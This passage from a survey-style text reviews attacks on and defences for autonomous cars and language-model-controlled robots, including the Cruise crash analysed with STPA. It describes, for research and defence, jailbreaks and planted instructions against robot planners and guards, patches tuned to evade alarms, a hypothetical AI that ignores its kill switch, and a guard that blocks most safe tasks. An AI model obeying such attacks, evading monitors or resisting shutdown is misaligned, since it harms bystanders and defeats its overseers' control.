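Models sometimes comply with harmful requests without being tricked. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, they refused far fewer harmful requests when they controlled a robot, and the tests used little or no adversarial wording. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models often warned about the danger when asked in text, but they never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion in the 174 real robot trials in which they complied. Only one of the five tasks was directly harmful, and each had a single wording,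 so the exact refusal rates could be quite different for other requests.

A larger study found a similar weakness in simulation. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions for a medical robot, and on average they complied with 54 percent. The paper suggests that the answer format may be partly responsible. A robot's planner usually has to produce commands in a fixed structure, while developers train models to refuse mainly in ordinary conversation.

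Vision-language-action models may have no refusal behavior for an attacker to bypass. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) cites tests that gave the models pairs of tasks, one safe and one unsafe, that required the same movement. The models carried out both.

### How much survives outside the laboratory

The failed sign attacks and the slow lidar crash support the view that researchers often overstate the danger. Getting past one safeguard also doesn't always cause harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that jailbreaks got past a guard called RoboGuard 82 percent of the time but led to a hazard in only 24 percent of cases, because the guard could still change the robot's plan.

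An attack that fails on most cars can still be dangerous. The stickers that hid a stop sign from one of Wang's four cars could endanger everyone who drives that model, even if they didn't work on the other three. A robotaxi company's cars are even more alike, so an attack that works on one could work on thousands. Wang and colleagues used attacks that other researchers had published by 2022, and had no access to the cars' software. Their results show that those attacks transfer poorly, but don't rule out a better one.

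Attacks through language have carried over to commercial products more readily, probably because the attacker can use the same microphone as the owner. Huang, Li and colleagues, who found that commercial robots sometimes move when nobody has asked them to, also tested whether an attacker could exploit this. On Unitree's G1 humanoid, they found inputs that triggered 94 percent of the available actions without asking for any of them. In one case, they asked for code that happened to contain the name of a punching action, and the robot threw a punch. They could also combine triggers to make Booster's K1 perform a series of movements they chose.

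In the simplest documented attack on robotaxis, which required no knowledge of AI, protesters in San Francisco discovered in July 2023 that placing a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet would immobilise it until somebody removed the cone. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulator. Attacks that made a car stop often worked on several driving systems, possibly because every system has to stop for what appears to be an obstacle in the road. Attacks on steering usually had to be tailored to each system, as different systems may steer in different ways.

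## Defences against deliberate attack

Engineers can strengthen an autonomous system's model, check its sensors, secure the channels that carry its software and commands, or limit its final action, but none of these measures stops every attack. For example, protesters stopped robotaxis with traffic cones. A better neural network or a more secure computer would not have prevented this, because the protesters didn't deceive the network or break into the computer.

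### Training a model on attacks

The most direct way to strengthen a model is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model while they train it. For each training picture $x$ with correct label $y$, a program searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the model's error $L$. The developers then adjust the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error, and repeat:

$$\min_\theta\; E\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

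The limit $\varepsilon$ sets how large a change the attacker may make.

Adversarial training makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In an experiment that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017, a network with ordinary training recognised 95 percent of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Adversarial training reduced this to 87 percent, but raised accuracy under a strong attack from almost nothing to 46 percent. One explanation is that networks normally add up thousands of faint clues, which are useful on ordinary pictures but easy for an attacker to reverse, and that adversarial training makes them rely on fewer, stronger clues. A car's network would be less accurate on every trip, in exchange for partial protection against an attack that may never happen.

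Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried a lighter version on OpenVLA, an openly available model that controls robot arms. They retrained only the part that processes images, so that its output for an image with an adversarial patch stayed close to the original output for the same image without the patch. On average across four sets of simulated tasks, the failure rate under their own attack fell from 100 to 66 percent, while the rate without an attack rose only from 25 to 27 percent. Under two attacks not used in the training, the failure rate fell from 97 percent to 78 percent for one and 61 percent for the other. On the longest tasks, the retrained model still failed 87 to 97 percent of the time under attack, compared with 49 percent without one.

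Simple image filters seem to offer even less protection. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* reports that attacks succeeded roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time whether or not the researchers blurred or compressed the camera image.

### Certified robustness and its small radius

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may find a change that the training missed. *Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, does give one. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. Then no change to the picture smaller than

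$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. At worst, a change of size $d$ reduces the winning label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, a change of 0.5 reduces it from 90 to 61 percent, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50 percent, at which point another label could win.

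The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. By this measure, a radius of 0.64 is tiny:

| Change to the picture | Size |
|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 |
| 10,000 pixels each change by 0.01, as in the invisible attack of the last section | 1 |
| 400 pixels each change by 0.5, as in the printed patch of the last section | 10 |

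For the guarantee to cover the patch with the same $p$, the noise would need a strength of 7.8, nearly eight times the whole brightness range. No network could recognise anything through that much noise. The guarantee does not cover false lidar returns at all, since they can move a measured point by 15 metres or add a cluster of points without changing any pixel.

The method is also slow. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9 percent confident only that $p$ is at least about 0.93. At 10 milliseconds per copy, the check would take a second, during which a car at 30 miles an hour covers 13 metres.

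Patches need a different kind of certificate. Engineers can assume a maximum patch size and choose a set of overlapping masks, for example 36, so that at least one always hides the patch completely. If the model produces nearly the same action with each mask in turn, that action must be close to the one it produced with the patch hidden. *CertVLA* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to robot movements, using two masks at a time. Running the model repeatedly takes a lot of computing. An attacker who knows about the defence can use a patch larger than the masks allow for, or make the actions differ between masks. If the robot stops whenever they differ, the attacker can stop it at will.

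### Checking one sensor against another

Xu and colleagues noticed that the patches their program produced often looked like robot arms. They suspect that the model's image processing depends too heavily on the arm's appearance, since an arm is in nearly every training picture. But a robot doesn't need a camera to locate its own arm, because sensors in the joints measure their angles. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* describes a check based on this:

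1. Calculate from the joint angles where the arm should appear in the camera image.
2. Find the parts of the image that the model's internal features represent as the arm.
3. Raise an alarm if the two are too far apart.
4. Mask the regions that contribute most to the mismatch, a few at a time, until it falls below the alarm threshold or the software reaches a limit on masking.

In simulation with OpenVLA, the defence raised the success rate under attack from between 0 and 10 percent to between 40 and 75 percent, depending on the attack and the tasks. It changed the success rate without an attack by no more than 3 percentage points. With a patch in view, a real robot arm succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the defence and 5 of 20 without it.

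The check also detected a picture of a second robot arm, which camera-only detectors mostly missed because the picture looked natural. To defeat the check, an attacker has to falsify the joint readings as well, or find a patch that disguises the object the robot should pick up without changing the arm's appearance. The researchers say their method would not catch such a patch.

Cars can compare sensor readings in a similar way. If a lidar detects a vehicle ahead, a camera should detect it in the same direction, and a radar should measure a closing speed that matches how fast the lidar's distance reading is shrinking. A real vehicle also blocks the lidar's laser from reaching the road behind it. An attacker who knows about these checks has to deceive several sensors at once, with signals that agree on position and speed.

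The benefit of using several sensors depends on what the car does when they disagree. If a car brakes when either its camera or its lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker can make it brake by deceiving one of them. If it waits for both to agree, deceiving one is enough to hide a real obstacle. Adding a radar and taking a majority vote means the attacker has to deceive two sensors in either case. But an attacker can wait for a foggy night that blinds the camera, and then needs to deceive only one more sensor to hide an obstacle. Li and colleagues, who reviewed over 500 papers, consider the fragility of such sensor combinations one of the field's overlooked problems.

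### Testing whether an echo is genuine

A lidar or radar can test its echoes because it sends out the signal itself. In the simplest test, the sensor skips some pulses at random. A real object reflects nothing when there is no pulse, so an echo that arrives in the gap must have another source. If the sensor skips 1 pulse in 100, an attacker who blindly sends 1,000 false echoes has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing every gap.

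An informed attacker would wait to detect each real pulse before sending a false echo. A device 20 metres from the car that does this can't make an object appear closer than 20 metres, because its false echo can't arrive before a real echo from that distance. Every 10 nanoseconds of delay in its electronics makes the object appear another 1.5 metres farther away. To make an object appear closer, the attacker has to move the device closer or predict the next pulse, so the timing must be hard to predict. The lidar attack by Sato and colleagues defeated one kind of patterned pulse with some knowledge of the sensor's timing.

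A challenge signal can reveal an attack, but it does not restore the lost measurements. If an attacker floods the receiver with light, the car still has to rely on its other sensors or stop. Challenge signals also don't work for cameras, which only receive light and so have no signal to withhold.

Since 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have broadcast data that lets receivers verify their navigation messages. An attacker can't forge these messages without a secret key, but can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly later. The messages still pass verification, and the delay shifts the calculated position. To detect this, the receiver needs an accurate clock or a second way of finding its position.

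### Signed software and authenticated commands

A manufacturer can sign each software update with a secret key, and its cars can refuse any update whose signature doesn't match. Changing a single character makes the signature invalid. An informed attacker would therefore try to steal the key, or add malicious code before the company signs the update. The attacker could also offer the car an old update with a valid signature and a known flaw. Cars can prevent this by rejecting older versions. Signing doesn't reveal backdoors, so a company can unknowingly sign a model that learned one from poisoned data.

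Engineers often protect messages between a car's computers with a short code that the sender calculates from the message, a shared secret key and a counter. The counter prevents an attacker from recording a valid "brake" message and replaying it later. An attacker without the key has to guess the code. A 24-bit code has about 16.8 million possible values, so an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second needs less than five hours on average to guess correctly. The receiving computer should therefore raise an alarm after a few wrong codes.

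These defences don't help if the attacker controls a computer that holds the key. Gong and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a tampered installation package stole a robot's credentials, letting the attacker send forged control messages with valid authentication. They also cite flaws in the security software of ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware, that let attackers send messages to components they had no permission to reach.

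A robot's own language model can also send harmful commands with valid authentication if someone has manipulated it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate that compares each command with a mission the operator has signed, and blocks commands that go beyond it, such as entering another area or changing the goal. In 60 trials, an attacking language model revised its planted instructions after each reply from the robot's model, and got the robot's model to violate the mission 36 times. The gate blocked all 36 violations and another 50 from a set of fixed attacks. Even with all 86 blocked, the true miss rate could still be around 3 percent. An attacker who knew the mission would also look for harmful commands that it allows. For example, a mission to carry boiling water across a kitchen may not account for a toddler on the floor.

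### Guards for robots that follow instructions

Other guards are designed to check whether a plan is dangerous in the robot's surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which uses a separate language model that never receives the user's instructions. This model applies general rules, such as not harming anyone, to the robot's current map and writes the resulting rules in formal logic. Conventional software then checks the plan against these rules and replaces it if it breaks any of them.

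In the developers' simulations, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 92.3 to 2.3 percent, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. The formal check is reliable, so most of the remaining failures came from the rules that the language model wrote. In some cases, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, so an attacker who hides a person from the robot's sensors could defeat the guard.

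The independent comparison in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* was less favourable. Jailbreaks led to a harmful result in 48 percent of runs without a guard and in 24 percent with RoboGuard. The two studies used different robots, tasks and attacks. One likely reason for the gap is that the comparison covered household dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, while the developers' tests mostly concerned where a wheeled robot should go.

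The comparison tested six guards in a simulated home, with OpenAI's GPT-4o controlling the robot. These are some of the results:

| Guard | Harmful result under attack | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, checking the plan and a camera image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
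| Llama Guard, checking the plan only | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan only | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe, model-written rules for each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

Among these guards, better protection came with more disruption. RoboSafe prevented most of the harm, largely by keeping the robot from acting. It also made safe tasks take more than four times as long. If a family gave a robot 20 safe instructions a day, RoboSafe would block about 18 of them, and the family would probably switch RoboSafe off.

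The trade-off between stopping attacks and blocking safe instructions varies with how a guard is used. When Llama Guard checked the instruction's text before the robot made a plan, harmful results fell to 20.1 percent and only 2.7 percent of safe instructions were blocked. Adding a camera image made both Llama Guard and EMBGuard miss more attacks. The researchers suggest that ordinary household scenes may have biased the guards towards judging a request safe.

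### Defences at the wrong layer

A defence can work as designed and still not address the attack. If a false lidar signal hides a person from a delivery robot, a language guard will still allow the order to drive forward because its wording is harmless, and authentication will accept it because it comes from the right computer. A safety filter that uses the same lidar will calculate a clear path. Feng and colleagues warn that attacks on sensing can cause unsafe movements in this way without any check on meaning detecting them. Comparing the lidar data with camera images might reveal the attack.

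Across the 96 papers they reviewed, Gong and colleagues found that engineers often put the defence where the harm appears rather than where the attack enters. For example, a monitor may block a violent arm movement, but the poisoned model that produced it will produce others. Many defences also require access to a model's weights, which a robot maker doesn't have if it rents the model from another company. Few of the studies measured how much a defence disrupts normal work.

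Defences designed for chatbots transfer poorly to robots. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues point out that the command "move forward" is safe in an open space but catastrophic near a cliff, so a list of forbidden words cannot determine whether to allow it. Ma and colleagues note that an attacker who rearranges objects around a robot bypasses digital defences entirely, and that the attack may keep working after a software update.

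If the planner and its guard are both language models, the same jailbreak may defeat both. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend monitors whose weaknesses differ from those of the system they check.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Most defences look better in tests than they would against a real opponent, because the tests use attacks designed before the defence existed. A real opponent can study the defence and change tactics.

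In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient, which attack programs use to work out which way to change each pixel. This stopped standard attacks without making the classifiers much more robust. The researchers used modified attacks to defeat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

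Defences for language models have also failed against new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original studies had reported almost no successful attacks.

A fair test gives the attacker the details of the defence and includes the defence in the attack's goal. To evade an alarm, for example, the attack program can search for the patch that maximises

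$$(\text{disruption to the robot}) - \lambda \times (\text{alarm score}).$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on staying hidden. When the joint-sensor check's developers ran this test, a patch trained with a small $\lambda$ disrupted the robot but set off the alarm, while one trained with a large $\lambda$ avoided the alarm but disrupted the robot little more than random noise did. This is better evidence than any number of tests with fixed attacks, although it covers only one attack method, one model and one set of tasks.

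RoboGuard also held up fairly well against jailbreaks, which succeeded 2.5 percent of the time when the attacking program could observe only the guard's inputs and outputs, and 5.2 percent when it also had access to the guard's internal state and the robot's map. But the program used only 15 language-model queries per attack, and a determined attacker could use thousands.

An adaptive test can also be too weak. In the *AuthGuard-R* trials, the attacking model could revise its wording but still succeeded less often against the planner than the fixed attacks did. Testers should therefore try several kinds of attack and keep increasing the effort until the success rate stops rising.

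### Vehicle cybersecurity rules

Carmakers can't defend against every conceivable attack, so ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, sets out a way of choosing. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, work out possible routes of attack, and rate both the harm and the feasibility of each. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. The engineers then decide whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it with another party or accept it. A robotaxi company's ratings might look like this:

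| Attack | Harm | Feasibility | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone on the bonnet | Moderate | High | Staff who can reach the car quickly |
| False lidar echoes at speed | Severe | Low | Random pulse timing and a check against radar |
| Malicious update with a stolen key | Severe | Very low | Secure key storage and staged updates |

These ratings go out of date. A lidar attack that needs a team of specialists today may need only a download and a few hundred dollars of equipment once somebody publishes the design.

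UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021, requires manufacturers to protect vehicles against cyberattacks in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. It also has to test its protections, monitor attacks on vehicles already on the road and report to the authorities at least once a year. The EU has applied the rule to all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't use this approval system, so the regulation doesn't cover the robotaxis in San Francisco.

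An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, such as forged messages, compromised updates and stolen keys. It also mentions manipulating what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The annex doesn't set a pass mark for adversarial patches or false lidar echoes, so protection against them depends largely on how thoroughly the manufacturer analyses the risk and how closely the authority checks the analysis.

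Household robots fall outside both sets of rules. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of connected products to assess cybersecurity risks and fix vulnerabilities. Most of these duties start in December 2027, but a secure connection will not stop a robot from obeying a harmful spoken request.

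## Accidents with several sources, and safeguards that conflict

Most safeguards, such as a household robot's secure connection, protect against only some dangers, so engineers give a machine several. A single fault seldom gets past all of them, and the serious accidents that remain tend to involve several faults at once. The Tempe crash combined a blindspot, a deliberate delay in braking and an inattentive operator. Safeguards can also work against each other, as probably happened when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023.

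### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) merged the report's separate timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and he advises readers to assume that the report shows the company in the best possible light.

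At 9:29 pm on 2 October, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into it against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

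| Seconds from the robotaxi's first contact | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 to −5.3 | The car speeds up while the woman is in its lane, because its software predicts that she will be gone in time | Possibly rogue agency |
| −4.8 | The software predicts paths for the woman and the Nissan that could collide, but checks only for conflicts with its own path | Planning error |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles an hour | Outside the robotaxi |
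| −2.0 to −0.3 | The software keeps losing track of her | Blindspot |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer away from an unidentified object | Blindspot, which delays the braking |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its software registers a collision from the side | Blindspot |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then pulls forward with her underneath | Blindspot |
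| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop | None; a safeguard works |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet | |

The first row is hard to classify. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If Cruise meant its cars to follow that rule, this car went beyond its limits. If Cruise accepted such behaviour, the car did what its designers wanted and the fault is theirs.

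The car's software mistook the frontal collision for a side collision. The software infers where an impact occurred from the object's tracked position just beforehand. The woman was so close that the lidars could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side collision it was supposed to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, out of traffic.

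The vehicle was already in the outermost lane, where its rules allowed it to stop. But its map misclassified the lane's edge, so the software looked for another place to stop. One of the side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified them.

Under the repair test, giving the software the pedestrian's true position would have prevented the dragging, and a correct map probably would have too. Neither would have prevented the first impact. The pull-over wasn't rogue agency, because Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a side collision. Its behavior didn't oscillate and nobody attacked the car, so most of the fault lay in several blindspots that compounded each other. Exponent found no hardware or software faults and said it could not assign the crash a single root cause.

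It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent says it might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Exponent also calculates that the car would have avoided her completely if it had braked 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane. These findings are hard to reconcile, because reacting to the Nissan's collision would have given the car another 2.1 seconds. Koopman's view that the car missed usable warnings seems more plausible, though Exponent makes a good case that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

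Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) objected in a commentary that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is an incomplete account of the crash. That is fair, since a human driver started it. But Exponent says an attentive human would have noticed the impact and not driven on.

Remote staff in Arizona had no chance to intervene because the car had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second video clip reached them (Fortune, 2024). Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars so quick to clear the road because earlier robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. If he is right, a safeguard against blocked streets led to the dragging.

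### Hazard analysis of a control structure

Engineers have a method for finding dangers of this kind, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the method's handbook, which assumes that accidents can come from "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed". Analysts follow four steps:

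1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury, and the hazard is a car that moves while somebody is underneath it.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. The driving software commands the brakes and motors, remote staff can command the car, managers set rules for both, and regulators can suspend the company's permits.
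3. Take each command and work out when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or late, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time.
4. Find out how each dangerous case could arise. Either the controller gives the wrong command, or the machine doesn't receive it or carry it out properly.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with a van, but dangerous if a person is under the car.

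Applied to the Cruise crash, the third and fourth steps give entries like these:

| Controller | Command | How it was unsafe | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake | Too late | It had lost track of the woman |
| Driving software | Pull over | Given with a person under the car | It had registered a side collision |
| Remote staff | Stay where you are | Not given in time | The car moved before they had a picture |
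| Cruise's managers | Pause the driverless fleet | Given 24 days later | They treated the crash as an extremely rare event |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Suspend the permit | Given 22 days later | It at first had no information about the dragging |

The last two rows show why analysts include people and organisations. One remote worker had seen the car pulling over, but Cruise's crisis team did not learn of the dragging until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the video Cruise showed the department later that day ended at the car's first stop. The department learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

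Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad internet connections, and did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving federal investigators a false record with intent to influence them, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.

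STPA's main advantage is that analysts start from a command and don't have to foresee the events that lead up to it. They can ask what happens if the car pulls over with somebody underneath without first imagining a Nissan throwing a pedestrian across a lane. Koopman reports that Cruise's staff called tracking the woman through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". The answer to the analysts' question leads directly to a requirement like the one Koopman proposes, that before the car moves, it must have established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be under it.

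Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and describes a narrower remedy, an update to the collision software that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

Such a table is easy to fill in after a crash. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a related method, CAST, which investigators use to analyze past accidents with the same kind of control diagram. Analysts using STPA have the harder task of finding the dangerous command beforehand, among hundreds of others. STPA gives no probabilities to help them decide which commands to deal with first.

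### Tracing how people lose control of an AI system

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use the same method to work out how people could lose control of AI. Their model has a human controller, a process that contains an AI, a channel for commands and a channel for feedback. They list how an advanced AI could make each of these parts fail.

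In one of the scenarios, an AI with a kill switch has goals its designers didn't intend, and it obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. In STPA's terms, the stop command is missing or lasts for the wrong length of time, and part of the cause is the operator's mistaken belief about the machine. This is a useful way to describe Palisade's robot dog, because engineers can then ask whether the operator had good reason to think the button would work, as well as what the model's goals were.

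In other scenarios, the AI does not misbehave. Safety rules may be missing because regulators have not kept up with the technology, or a company may depend on the system too heavily to switch it off. Barrett and colleagues expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because AI can act much faster than its supervisors. The Cruise car began to pull over less than two seconds after the impact, so even an alert remote worker would have been too late.

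The analysis leaves out attackers, groups of AI agents, and automated controllers, which excludes a good deal of robotics. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods, and they say that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. They also consider the objection that a sufficiently advanced AI might be uncontrollable, which would make a diagram of its controls useless. They reply that the diagram could still help designers recognise that the AI is uncontrollable and decide not to build it. That works only if the diagram exposes the problem, and the kill-switch scenario suggests it might not, because a switch that the AI will ignore looks the same in the diagram as one that works.

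### Five conflicts between safeguards

STPA often leads to new requirements, and a requirement that prevents one unsafe command can cause another. For example, Koopman's rule about locating pedestrians would leave more cars stopped in the road.

Suppressing false alarms can hide real dangers. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second, raises a false alarm in 1 image out of 100, and detects a real obstacle in 90 percent of images. If the car reacts only after three detections in a row, the false alarm rate falls to one in a million, assuming errors in successive images are independent. But the car has only a 73 percent chance of reacting to a real obstacle by the third image, and at 30 miles an hour it travels at least 2.7 metres farther before reacting. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was a cruder version of the same idea, which Macrae calls "action suppression".

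Reacting too readily is also dangerous. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to the recall summary *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

An emergency stop that is easy to trigger helps attackers as well as bystanders. The protesters who immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones did so just by triggering a safety precaution. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that the hidden trigger in a backdoored model can act as a "kill switch". The danger grows with the number of machines that one command can stop. A company that can halt 4,000 cars at once has a good defence against a faulty update, but anyone who steals its credentials could cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan whenever they chose.

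The switch can be made harder to use with a password, a second person's approval or a button that someone has to hold down, but each of these delays the stop. If a worker has to hold a button for three seconds, a robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels another 1.5 metres. The Cruise car's wheel monitor also caused a delay. It responded to an accumulated mismatch between the wheels rather than to the first slip, so it triggered a stop two seconds after the car had registered that a wheel was spinning. A monitor that responded to every slip would stop the car even for a brief slip on wet leaves.

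Engineers can ease this conflict by deciding how easy a switch should be to trigger based on what it stops. A button on a robot arm can act instantly, because an accidental press wastes a few minutes' work, while a command that halts a whole fleet can require two people.

More sensors give attackers more targets. The roadside lidar attack by Sato and colleagues, for example, would have no effect on a car without a lidar. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of deceiving each sensor. With three sensors, the chance of hiding an obstacle from all of them falls to 0.1 percent. But if the car brakes whenever any sensor detects something, the chance of forcing it to brake rises from 10 to 27 percent. Extra sensors can also interfere with each other without an attacker, which was one reason Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake.

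Requests for human help can overwhelm the people who provide it, as Waymo's confirmation requests did in the San Francisco blackout. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a constant stream of alerts can make operators misinterpret information and respond late. This risk complicates another of Koopman's proposals, that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. Waiting would probably have prevented the car in San Francisco from dragging the woman. But in an earthquake, hundreds of cars might register an impact within the same minute and stand in the road until somebody answered.

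### One independent safety layer

Some researchers think that a single safety layer, separate from the AI, could protect against all four sources. Barez comes close to this view in calling for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right. Feng and colleagues also want hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands, but only alongside checks on what a plan means.

The Cruise crash is good evidence for the idea. A contact strip along the car's underside, wired to cut power to the motor and apply the brakes whenever something pressed on it, would have prevented most of the dragging. It would have done so whether the pull-over came from a mistaken side collision, a planner with a bad goal, an unstable controller or a forged command. It would also have settled two of the conflicts. It needs no remote staff, and it can act at once because the software cannot switch it off.

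The strip would not have prevented the first impact, because the car would have needed to track a falling person and anticipate their path. The other conflicts would also remain. Engineers would have to choose how much pressure triggers the strip, and a setting that detects a child's arm may also detect packed snow. Anyone could stop the car by pushing a box under it. The strip would also add another sensor with wiring that needs protection.

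A safety layer also gives commands, and these can be unsafe in the same four ways as any others. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) therefore sensibly applies STPA to a neural-network controller and its safety layer together. For the strip, the analysis would soon identify a car that stops on a railway crossing with a cardboard box under it, when it should keep moving. To handle this case, engineers would have to give the layer a way to tell that the car is on a crossing and that the object is a box. The layer would then depend on perception, like the software it was meant to guard.

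## Measuring the risk and arguing that a system is safe

Whether robotaxis should have a contact strip underneath depends on how often it would prevent a car from dragging someone and how often it would stop a car somewhere dangerous. Both events are rare, so a company could operate robotaxis for years without learning either rate. The same difficulty affects every claim that an autonomous system is safe enough.

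### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of causing a death in every mile. The probability that it drives $N$ miles without one is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN},$$

which falls to 5 percent when $pN$ is about 3. If a fleet has driven $N$ miles without a death, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its rate is below $3/N$.

RAND, a US research institute, applied this to self-driving cars in 2016. US roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that its cars match that rate, a company would need $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Waymo's fleet would take about two years at its pace in California last summer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 death rate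 at 1.10, so the required mileage has hardly changed.

The idea was not new. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND's paper mentions neither of two aerospace studies that preceded it by almost 25 years.

A car twice as safe as human drivers can easily fail this test, because it still has a 78 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. If a fleet's record includes one death, whoever was to blame, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the requirement rises to 435 million miles. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle.

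Koopman told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs to drive about a billion miles before anyone can judge its fatality rate. At the human rate, there would be about 11 deaths over that distance, so five or fewer would be good evidence that the car is safer. But a car with half the human death rate would have five or fewer only slightly more than half the time.

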